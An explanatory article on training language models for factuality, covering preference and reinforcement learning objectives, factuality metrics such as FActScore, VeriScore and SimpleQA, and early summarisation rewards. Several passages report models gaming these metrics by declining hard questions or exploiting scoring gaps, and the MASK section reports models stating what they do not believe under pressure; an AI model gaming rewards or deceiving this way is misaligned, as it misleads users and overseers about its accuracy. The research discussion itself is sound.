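# Training Language Models to Be Factual by Reinforcement Learning: History and Failure Modes

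## What does it mean to train a language model to be factual?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. The resulting text is fluent, but some of it is false. Factuality training is further training meant to reduce those falsehoods. Developers have the model write answers, score them for accuracy, and adjust the model to make the more accurate ones more likely.

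### Factuality, faithfulness and honesty

A factual statement accurately describes the world. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's factuality as its ability to produce content that adheres to common sense, domain-related facts and world knowledge.

Faithfulness is agreement with a supplied text, such as an article that the model has to summarise. A summary that repeats its source's mistake is faithful but false, and a summary can also add a true detail that its source doesn't support. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan et al., 2020) gives the example of a news article about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London. The article never mentions the year of the election, but one system's summary correctly added "2016". Human annotators checked summaries of 500 articles for the paper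 and found that over 90% of the material that systems had added from outside the source articles was wrong.

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) distinguish honesty from truthfulness by how each would be tested. A test of truthfulness compares a statement with the world, while a test of honesty compares it with what the system believes. They prefer truthfulness as a standard, partly because it doesn't require settling what it means for a machine to believe something, and partly because a system rewarded for false statements could satisfy an honesty rule by coming to believe them.

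Beliefs can be partly measured, however. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives under no pressure, provided that it answers related questions consistently. The benchmark then puts the model in a situation that rewards saying something else. Across 27 models of that time, accuracy rose with the amount of computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). A model that knows more can therefore still say what it does not believe. A model can also sincerely repeat a common misconception, an error that factuality training should correct.

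Papers apply the word "hallucination" inconsistently across these distinctions. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses it both for conflict with world knowledge and for failures of faithfulness. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses it more narrowly, so that judging hallucination requires only a comparison with the evidence the model was supposed to use, while judging factuality requires an external oracle. Published hallucination rates also have different denominators, which may be all claims, all questions, or only the questions that the model did not answer correctly.

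### Why predicting the next word does not reward accuracy

Pre-training, the first and largest round of training, trains a model only to give high probability to the next token in a vast collection of text. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed text, and it doesn't measure whether that text is true.

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) uses a question about the birthplace of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, which is Paris, to show that a less factual model can have a lower training loss. A model that almost always replies "idk, probably Paris?" is nearly always right, but web pages do not word the fact that way. The model therefore gives almost no probability to the sentences it meets in training, and its loss is enormous. A second model spreads its probability over many phrasings and many birthplaces,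 including Antarctica. It will sometimes name the wrong place, but its loss is much lower because it gives some probability to whatever the page says. As a hypothetical example, if the first model gave the sentence on the page one chance in a million and the second gave it one in a hundred, their losses would be 13.8 and 4.6.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that pre-training fits a probability distribution to data, a task called density estimation. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors but fails completely at this task, while a well-trained model will probably still make certain kinds of error. A model trained to imitate text also repeats mistakes in proportion to how common they are. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, observe that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but should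 not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

### The stages of training

A language model that has only been pre-trained tends to continue text rather than answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the pre-trained version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, answers with two sentences about Bush and his terms of office.

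Lambert groups those later stages under three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, which mostly teaches it the question-and-answer format. Preference fine-tuning trains it on judgements about which of two answers is better, and largely changes its style. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and coding. The open Tülu 3 recipe used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, a million preference pairs and ten thousand prompts with checkable answers.

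Unlike these stages, factuality training mainly targets accuracy about the world. It is an added round that can start from a model fresh from pre-training or from a finished chatbot. The starting point matters when comparing gains, because the two leave different room for improvement.

### The objective

Most preference and reinforcement learning for language models pursues some version of one objective:

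$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from a collection $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is an answer. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a single number for how good the answer is. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the model's answers to them. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually taken at the end of supervised fine-tuning.

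The second term is called the KL penalty because its average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. An answer that is ten times more likely than under the reference model receives a penalty of $\beta\log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. A large $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point, while a small one lets it change more to increase the reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward is reliable only for answers similar to those used to build it, and without the penalty the model may collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers.

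The objective has an exact solution, in which the ideal model gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the reference model was equally likely to write two biographies, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, then training at $\beta=0.1$ makes the higher-reward one $e^{3}$, or about 20, times as likely as the other. At $\beta=1$ the ratio is only 1.35. Training of this kind re-weights answers that the reference model could already give, so a fact it would almost never state needs a very large reward advantage to become likely. Accuracy affects training only through the reward $r$, so if $r$ measures something slightly different, the model will move towards that instead.

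### DPO, PPO and GRPO

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the method of Rafailov and colleagues. It needs no separate reward model, only pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better ($y_w$) and one worse ($y_l$). They turned the exact solution around, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, and inserted the result into the Bradley–Terry model, a classical formula that derives the chance of one item beating another from the difference in their scores. The part of the solution that is hard to compute cancels out, leaving this loss:

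$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The average now runs over the collected pairs, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, the model equals its reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update raises the better answer's probability relative to the worse one's, and the push is strongest on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. For factuality, the better answer is the one with the higher accuracy score. DPO uses only the order of the two scores, so a pair scoring 0.9 and 0.5 carries the same label as a pair scoring 0.71 and 0.70.

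Proximal policy optimization (PPO) optimizes the reward directly. The model writes answers, and a second network, the value model, predicts how much reward to expect. PPO then makes tokens more likely if the outcome was better than predicted and less likely if it was worse, and it limits the size of each update. The value model is usually about as large as the language model itself, so PPO takes a lot of memory and compute.

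Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics, drops the value model. It samples several answers to the same question and compares them with one another. Each answer's advantage, the number that decides how strongly and in which direction to push it, is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes four biographies of one person, and the reward is the share of claims that a checker finds correct:

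| Biography | Reward | Reward minus mean (0.7) | Advantage (divided by 0.224) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.4 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

Training then makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely. The arithmetic would be the same if biography A consisted of a single true sentence.

The division can turn small errors by the checker into large advantages. If the four rewards were 0.72, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.68, the best answer would still get an advantage of +1.26, almost as much as before, even though the gaps might be only noise. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant called Dr. GRPO that only subtracts the mean, which would give the best answer in this group an advantage of +0.02.

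### Offline and online training

In offline preference training, developers collect answers once, rank them, and train on that fixed set. This takes little compute and is stable, but as the model changes, the stored answers become less like what it currently writes. In online reinforcement learning, also called on-policy training, the current model writes new answers at every step, and the algorithm scores them and updates the model accordingly.

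Factuality work has mostly used DPO offline and PPO or GRPO online, but DPO can also run online if the model keeps generating new answer pairs. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compared these options on tasks with and without checkable answers. Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, and both clearly beat offline DPO. A semi-online version of DPO, which updates the answer-generating model only occasionally, came close to the fully online methods. Whether online training helps factuality as much depends on the factuality score, because a model trained online can keep learning to exploit new flaws in it.

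### Why factuality is harder to reward than mathematics or code

A program can compare a mathematical result with the known answer, or run a piece of code and see whether it works. Short factual questions are nearly as easy to check if someone has already written down the answer. But as Chen and colleagues note, no consistent and precise method exists for verifying long answers, and asking a language model for an overall verdict does not solve the problem, because that model also hallucinates.

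One difficulty is that even a short text makes many claims. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had three commercial systems write short biographies, then split each biography into statements containing one piece of information. The biographies averaged between 26 and 41 statements, depending on the system. In ChatGPT's output, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so even a sentence is too large a unit to judge as true or false.

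People can do the checking, but they are slow. Tian and colleagues, drawing on that work, report that professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes per biography and that checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. This is affordable for an evaluation but impractical during training. *DeepSeekMath* used batches of 1,024 answers. At the same rates, checking one batch of biographies that size would take over 150 hours of human work and cost about $4,000, and training uses hundreds of batches. An automatic checker that looks up evidence for each claim eliminates the wages but only some of the delay. Chen and colleagues report that one widely used checker took about two minutes per answer before they sped it up.

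A reward function has to score even those claims that careful people sometimes disagree about. When Min and colleagues gave the same biography to two checkers, the checkers agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on which system wrote it. They disagreed, for example, about whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. He is widely known as the inventor of the metal detector, and the title of his Wikipedia article includes "inventor", but he commercialised a device that already existed.

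From about 2018, researchers rewarded summarisation models using automatic measures of a summary's quality or its agreement with the source, and later using human ratings. In 2023 Tian and colleagues used automatic fact-checkers to rank pairs of answers, then trained models offline on the rankings with DPO. Later offline methods changed how the training answers are chosen, or replaced the pairs with a label of good or bad for each answer or sentence. Since 2025 several groups have used factuality scores as rewards in online reinforcement learning with PPO or GRPO. Some train models to give long answers, and others train them on short questions, where the model may also earn reward by declining to answer.

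## How is the factuality of an answer scored?

Automatic scoring systems break a long answer into claims, look up evidence for each claim, and count how many the evidence supports. The answer's factual precision is $S/T$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. The main metrics differ in how they compute $S$ and $T$ and in how much credit they give an answer for saying more.

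### Extracting, retrieving and verifying

Scoring starts with a language model rewriting the answer, usually sentence by sentence, as atomic claims that each carry one piece of information. For FActScore, a metric designed around biographies, Min and colleagues used OpenAI's InstructGPT for this step and had people correct the results. A sentence in their data saying that Ylona Garcia has appeared in three named television shows became eight claims. Annotators found that Wikipedia supported four of them, including her appearance in the first show, but not her appearances in the other two. They marked the remaining two claims, that those other programmes are TV shows, as irrelevant because they matter only if she was in them. The sentence scores 4/8, or 0.50, if the denominator includes irrelevant claims, and 4/6, or 0.67, if it doesn't.

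The system then retrieves evidence for checking the claims. FActScore's automatic version takes five passages from the Wikipedia article about the biography's subject, while later systems search Google and collect the text snippets from the results page. Without retrieval, the verifier has to rely on what it learned in training, which works badly. When ChatGPT checked its own biographies without retrieved evidence, it gave them a score of 90%, compared with 58% from human checkers.

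In the last step, the verifier labels each claim using the retrieved evidence. FActScore's prompt adds "True or False?" after the claim. Evidence reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. One verifier accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh, a Canadian architect, is Nigerian, apparently because of his name. Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes by their best claim-level verifier and found that in 70% of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. For instance, rejecting the claim that an actor appeared in a film may require checking the whole article to confirm that the film isn't mentioned.

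### FActScore: precision against Wikipedia

For an answer $y$ with the list of atomic claims $\mathcal{A}_y$, and a knowledge source $\mathcal{C}$, FActScore is

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}_y}\mathbb{I}\left[a \text{ is supported by } \mathcal{C}\right]=\frac{S}{T}$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A model's score is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts that it answers. The definition gives every claim equal weight. It also assumes that the source does not contradict itself and that nobody could dispute whether it supports a claim. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these conditions reasonably well, though Wikipedia is incomplete. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 unsupported claims about little-known people and found support for three.

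Because the average covers only answered prompts, a model can improve its score by declining to answer. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the biographies and scored 58.3%, but it would have scored 50.0% if each refusal had counted as zero. Stopping early also helps, because in all three systems that Min and colleagues tested, the later parts of a biography were less accurate than the earlier ones. They suggest that the facts people usually give first, such as nationality and profession, are also the most common in training data, and that early errors lead to later ones.

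By default, the released code lowers the score of any answer with fewer than ten claims, according to its documentation as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms. The published formula has no such penalty, and some later work, including *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the metric, also omits it. An answer consisting of one true claim gets 100% without the penalty and less with it, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

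Min and colleagues compared their automatic scores with human ones. The best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score, but no variant was best for all of them. One variant gave ChatGPT 58.7%, almost exactly the human score, but gave PerplexityAI, which writes with the help of a search engine, 61.6% when the human score was 71.5%. Some of the accuracy comes from errors that cancel out. When ChatGPT was used to check its own biographies, it identified individual unsupported claims better than this variant did, but its overall estimate was worse, at 65.1%, because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, so they didn't cancel out. An accurate average over hundreds of biographies therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate score for any one of them, and training relies on scores for single answers.

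### SAFE and F1@K: web search and recall

In 2024, SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, extended this approach beyond biographies. It was released with LongFact, a set of prompts written by GPT-4 about concepts and particular objects across 38 topics. A request for as many details and examples as possible is added to each prompt, a practice that *FactAlign* (2024) follows.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes two steps that SAFE adds after extraction. The first rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name. FActScore doesn't need this step because it searches only one person's article, but a web search needs the name. In the second step, a language model judges whether the claim is relevant to the question, and SAFE removes it if not. The developers' example is an answer about the Eiffel Tower that mentions that the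 Nile is in Egypt. For each remaining claim, the model writes Google queries, reasons through the results and decides whether they support the claim. The original version of SAFE used GPT-3.5 Turbo for this work.

SAFE's relevance check can remove relevant claims. Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction on five texts and found that the check removed about 23 of 211 claims (11%), and that 58% of those removed were relevant. The exact error rate is uncertain because so few claims were removed. In one case, a user had asked about beautifully decorated castles, and the check discarded the construction dates of the castle that the answer gave as an example. Song and colleagues also point out that SAFE's developers compared its labels with human ones only on FActScore's biographies, so its accuracy on most LongFact topics remains an open question. The evidence source may matter less for SAFE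 than one would expect. *FactAlign* replaced Google with a Wikipedia search to save money, and its counts per answer still correlated with the original's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones.

SAFE also came with a score that takes recall, or completeness, into account. Nobody can list every fact that a good answer might contain, so the score uses a fixed target of $K$ supported claims instead:

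$$P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R_K=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

An answer with no supported claims scores 0. The harmonic mean is close to the smaller of its two inputs when they differ greatly, so a single correct sentence scores poorly, as does a long answer full of errors. Once an answer has $K$ supported claims, more supported claims can raise its score only by raising its precision.

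### VeriScore: only claims that evidence could settle

FActScore and SAFE both try to split the whole text into claims, including parts that no evidence could confirm. For example, SAFE extracted "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV" from personal anecdotes. Such claims can lower the score even if they aren't errors. SAFE also split a sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, the first of which was that Longwood House is a place. A fact split into near-duplicates counts several times. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which adapted SAFE to medical, legal and other questions, added a filter to remove opinions and other statements that a Google search could not verify.

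VeriScore, the metric of Song and colleagues, applies this restriction during extraction by taking only verifiable claims. Each claim describes a single event or state together with the details, such as time and place, needed to identify it, so "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." remains one claim. The extractor receives each sentence along with the question, up to three preceding sentences and one following sentence, so it can replace pronouns without a separate revision step. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query and gives the verifier the titles, links and snippets of up to ten results. A claim counts as supported only if the results back every part of it and contradict none.

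Human raters compared lists of claims from VeriScore and SAFE, and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements (93%). But Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance check to save time and money, and that check might have removed some of the weaker claims. To test verification, three annotators labelled claims using the same search results that the verifier would see. All three agreed on 82% of the 50 claims they had in common. GPT-4o, the best verifier for supported claims, reached an F1 of 0.84 on those claims and 0.73 on unsupported ones, where 1 means perfect agreement with the annotators.

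In the same study, annotators found that search results supported 55% of 320 claims, contradicted fewer than 3%, and did not settle the other 42%. Song and colleagues investigated 15 of the unsettled claims further. Two were too vague to check, the full web page confirmed one, a wider search found weak evidence against another, and 11 stayed unresolved. VeriScore counts both contradicted and unsettled claims as unsupported, so the label is weak evidence that a claim is false. VeriScore's precision therefore measures how much of an answer a quick search can confirm. Obscure but true statements lower precision, as do complex ones, such as a claim that one victory "solidified" a fighter's reputation.

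VeriScore uses F1@K and sets $K$ for each type of prompt to the median number of claims extracted from the responses of all the models being compared. $K$ was 32 on LongFact, 26 on biographies and 4 on a set of mostly short questions. Scores also depend heavily on the type of prompt. GPT-4o scored 86.7 on LongFact and 56.7 on biographies.

| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that count | All | Those that pass a relevance check | Verifiable ones |
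| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search |
| Score | $S/T$, with a penalty below ten claims in the released code | F1@K | F1@K |
| Comparison with human checkers | Best variant within 2 points of the human average | On biographies only | F1 of 0.84 on supported claims, 0.73 on unsupported ones |

### How K can decide the winner

Suppose two models answer the same question. Answer A makes 50 claims, of which 40 are supported. Answer B makes 20, of which 19 are supported.

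| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims / all claims | 40 / 50 | 19 / 20 |
| Unsupported claims | 10 | 1 |
| Factual precision | **0.80** | **0.95** |
| Recall at $K=40$ | 1.00 | 0.475 |
| F1@40 | **0.89** | **0.63** |
| Recall at $K=20$ | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| F1@20 | **0.89** | **0.95** |

B has higher precision and a higher F1@20, but A has a much higher F1@40. When an answer has no more than $K$ supported claims, F1@K simplifies to $2S/(T+K)$, which for B is $38/(20+K)$. A scores 0.89 at any $K$ up to 40, so it overtakes B between $K=22$, where B scores 0.90, and $K=23$, where B scores 0.88. The ranking thus depends on $K$, and the right $K$ cannot be determined from the question.

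Published values of $K$ differ by much more than this. Studies using LongFact prompts have set it at 32, 64, 100 and 178. *HalluLens* (2025) gives GPT-4 Turbo's scores on LongFact as 95.0 at $K=64$ and 66.4 at $K=178$. The rule for choosing $K$ also varies. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead of all extracted claims, which lowers the target and makes recall easier to achieve. The 2026 audit by Amatya and colleagues found that changing $K$, the evidence source or the judge moved scores more than any of the training methods they tested.

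Real models show the same tension between precision and length. In the tests by Song and colleagues, a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest precision of 16 models on LongFact, at 90.8%. But it wrote about half as many sentences as the June version and had a lower VeriScore, 64.7 against 77.6.

Chen and colleagues call $K$ "semi-arbitrary". They argue that a median over whichever models are being compared does not reflect how many claims a complete answer could contain, and that VeriScore's recall can exceed 1. The second objection applies only to the plain ratio $S/K$, because Song and colleagues' published formula caps recall at 1. The first is harder to answer, because adding a model that makes more claims can raise the median and lower every other model's score.

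### Detail level and win rate

Chen and colleagues instead report the detail level, $S$, alongside precision. This makes it possible to see differences that are not visible from precision alone. Min and colleagues found that the open models Alpaca and Vicuna had similar precision at the same model size, but Vicuna's biographies contained about three times as many claims. Word count would be a poor substitute for $S$, since a model can lengthen an answer with false claims.

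The right detail level depends on the question, so 19 supported claims may be too many for one and too few for another. The measure also counts all true claims equally, regardless of importance. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the succession but not how she returned to it and became queen. Every statement in such a biography may be correct even though it omits the main event. An answer can also gain supported claims by going off topic, and neither FActScore's automatic version nor VeriScore checks for this.

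F1@K has similar limitations, and it can penalise an answer for being brief when brevity is appropriate. On the short-question set where $K$ was 4, GPT-4o gave shorter, more direct answers than Claude 3 Haiku. Its VeriScore was lower (58.2 against 77.9), even though a slightly larger share of its claims were supported (74.7% against 72.7%).

Win rate is meant to measure how useful an answer is. A judge, usually another language model, sees a question with two answers and picks the better one. Chen and colleagues use GPT-4o to compare each trained model with its starting model, so 50% means no overall change. A model that gives true but irrelevant answers should lose these comparisons. But the judge does not look up the facts, and it can prefer a less accurate answer. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, beat Qwen 2.5 32B in 68% of comparisons, although its average precision was lower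 (38.3% versus 51.4%). Win rates also depend on the opponent. If two models each win 55% of comparisons against different starting models, those results don't show which of the two is better.

Because of these gaps, several measures should be reported together. Min and colleagues recommend giving the abstention rate and the average number of claims with every FActScore. Models exploit the same gaps when these scores are used as training rewards.

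### Short answers: SimpleQA and TruthfulQA

With short questions, $K$ is unnecessary, but the grader has to decide how to treat a refusal. SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced, contains 4,326 questions that each have one undisputed answer. Their authors kept only questions that at least one of several OpenAI models had got wrong. A language model compares each response with the reference answer and gives one of three grades:

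- **Correct:** the response contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
- **Incorrect:** the response contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges.
- **Not attempted:** the response does not give the full answer but contradicts nothing.

One question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" counts as correct, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" counts as incorrect because the extra name is wrong. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two. They estimate that about 3% of the questions have faults, such as a second valid answer.

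TruthfulQA has 817 questions that test whether models repeat common human falsehoods. Amatya and colleagues grade answers to it with SimpleQA's prompt and three labels, so they can report both benchmarks in the same way.

Let $c$, $i$ and $n$ be the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. Overall accuracy is $c/(c+i+n)$, and accuracy over attempted questions is $c/(c+i)$. The second measure rises whenever a model stops answering questions on which it does worse than its own average. For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right, then learns to decline the 50 hardest questions, of which it used to get 10 right. Its accuracy over attempted questions rises from 40% to 30/50, or 60%, while its overall accuracy falls from 40% to 30%.

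Amatya and colleagues observed a small version of this on 1,000 SimpleQA questions. Their starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, attempted 188 questions and got 34 right, or 18.1% of those it attempted. After training with FLAME, an offline method, it attempted 149 and got 32 right, so its score rose to 21.5% even though it gave two fewer correct answers.

Wei and colleagues therefore also report an F-score, the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which works out as

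$$F=\frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}$$

This score discourages excessive refusal but rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues show that a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure, but the true threshold is lower. Replacing a refusal with a guess that has probability $q$ of being right adds $2q$ to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, so guessing raises the expected score whenever $q$ is above half the current F-score. For GPT-4o, which scored 38.4%, the threshold was about 19%. Wei and colleagues suggest an alternative that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a refusal, and subtracts a chosen penalty for an error. With a penalty of 9 points, guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. The choice of penalty depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

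### What a hallucination rate measures

Chen and colleagues define the "hallucination rate" of a long answer as the share of its claims that are unsupported, which is one minus precision. Answer A above has a rate of 20% and answer B a rate of 5%. The rate counts a true claim as a hallucination if the search found no evidence for it.

For short questions, the rate can have at least three denominators. SimpleQA results from 2024 show how much the choice of denominator matters. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of questions correctly, got 60.8% wrong and declined 1.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly, got 36.1% wrong and declined 35.0%.

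| Wrong answers as a share of | Formula | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | $i/(c+i+n)$ | 60.8% | 36.1% |
| Attempted questions | $i/(c+i)$ | 61.4% | 55.5% |
| Questions not answered correctly | $i/(i+n)$ | 98.4% | 50.8% |

The gap between the two models is about 6 percentage points by one definition and 48 by another. The rate over attempted questions indicates how far to trust an answer the model gives. The rate over questions not answered correctly measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it lacks the right one. This rate doesn't measure how many questions the model can answer correctly, so a model with few correct answers can have a low rate if it usually declines. A model that declined every question would score a perfect 0% on the first and third measures.

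## Where did the idea of rewarding factual text come from?

Researchers first rewarded factual text in summarisation, where the source article already supplies the evidence. From 2021, researchers also trained models on people's judgements of answers to open questions. In both settings, they soon found that reducing unsupported statements conflicted with giving the reader more information.

### Comparing a summary with a reference

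In the late 2010s, researchers usually trained summarisation models to imitate human-written summaries. Some then used reinforcement learning to raise ROUGE, a score for how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE is a poor guide to accuracy. *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (Zhang, Merck and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "pneumonia is seen" and "pneumonia is not seen", which share most of their words but have opposite meanings.

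Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, added a reward for entailment. One text entails another if the second follows logically from the first. They trained a classifier on general collections of sentence pairs and used it to estimate the probability that the reference summary entails each sentence of the new one. The reward was the average of these probabilities, $\bar{p}$, multiplied by a length ratio:

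$$r=\bar{p}\times\frac{\text{tokens in the generated summary}}{\text{tokens in the reference summary}}$$

The reward multiplies a summary's average entailment score by the ratio of the summary's length to the reference's length, because very short sentences received misleadingly high entailment scores. With a 50-token reference, a 10-token summary that averages 0.9 earns only 0.18, while a 50-token summary that averages 0.6 earns 0.6. The ratio has no upper limit, so it could also reward excess length.

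The effect on entailment was small. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the average entailment score rose from 27.2% to 29.0%, and training on ROUGE alone had already raised it to 28.2%. Human judges compared a model trained with both the entailment reward and a modified ROUGE reward against an earlier system on 100 samples. They preferred the new model for relevance in 55 cases and the earlier one in 34. But "relevance" combined importance, correctness and lack of repetition, so this result is weak evidence about accuracy alone.

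Zhang and colleagues chose chest X-ray reports, a domain with a short list of possible facts. Radiologists describe their findings at length and then write a brief summary, which a model can learn to produce. Earlier research had found factual errors in about 30% of such model-written summaries. Zhang and colleagues used a rule-based program to record which conditions each summary reported as present. The reward was the share of conditions on which the generated summary agreed with the radiologist's, plus a ROUGE term in some versions.

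This reward penalises an omission as much as an invention. Suppose the program tracks ten conditions and the radiologist reports two. A summary that mentions neither scores 0.8, and so does one that reports both but invents two more. A model can also score fairly well by reporting nothing, since most conditions are absent from most patients. Zhang and colleagues therefore evaluated their models with a factual F1, which they calculated for each condition across all reports and then averaged.

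On reports from Stanford's hospital, training with the factual reward raised factual F1 from 55.9 to 65.9. Rewarding ROUGE alone raised it to 63.2, so most of the improvement didn't require a factual reward. Two radiologists then compared the original model's summaries of 50 reports with those of a model trained on both rewards. They judged the second model's summaries more correct and complete in 31% of comparisons and less so in 14%, but less fluent in 33% and more fluent in 7%.

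Here the rewards made the summaries more specific. The original model wrote "no significant interval change" in 34% of its summaries, whatever the findings, while radiologists did so in 17%. After training on both rewards, the model used the phrase in 24%. The program could count omissions because it had a complete list of the conditions that mattered. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that extending the method to text without such a list was an unsolved problem.

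### Comparing a summary with its source

A reward based on a reference summary is only as good as the reference. XSum, a widely used collection of about 200,000 BBC articles, treats each article's opening sentence as the summary of the rest. That sentence often contains details that appear nowhere else in the article. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) had people check a sample of these summaries, and the raters found only 23.6% fully supported by the article.

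Roit and colleagues therefore compared each generated summary with the article itself. They started from a model that had learned to imitate XSum's summaries and trained it with online reinforcement learning. An existing entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters read the article $x$ and the summary $y$, and estimated the probability that $x$ entails $y$. In the notation used earlier, the total reward for a summary was

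$$(1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y)\;-\;\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The second term is the KL penalty, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Dividing by $1-\alpha$ gives the standard objective with $\beta=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. The ideal model then gives each summary a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

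The exponent is 9 at $\alpha=0.1$ and 4 at $\alpha=0.2$, the two values that Roit and colleagues used for their main models. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write a detailed summary with an entailment probability of 0.6 and a vaguer one with 0.9. The ideal model would be about 38 times as likely to write the vaguer one at $\alpha=0.1$, and about 5 times as likely at $\alpha=0.2$.

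The main experiment used an 11-billion-parameter summariser. The classifier scored the full test set, and three people rated each summary in a sample of 100. All figures in the table except length are percentages.

| Model | Entailed (classifier) | Supported (raters) | Salient (raters) | Concise (raters) | Summary words found in article | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 | 68.9 | 21.7 |
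| Imitation of entailed summaries only | 74.5 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 | 69.2 | 20.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha=0.2$ | 83.2 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 | 72.1 | 20.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha=0.1$ | 94.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 | 75.0 | 17.7 |

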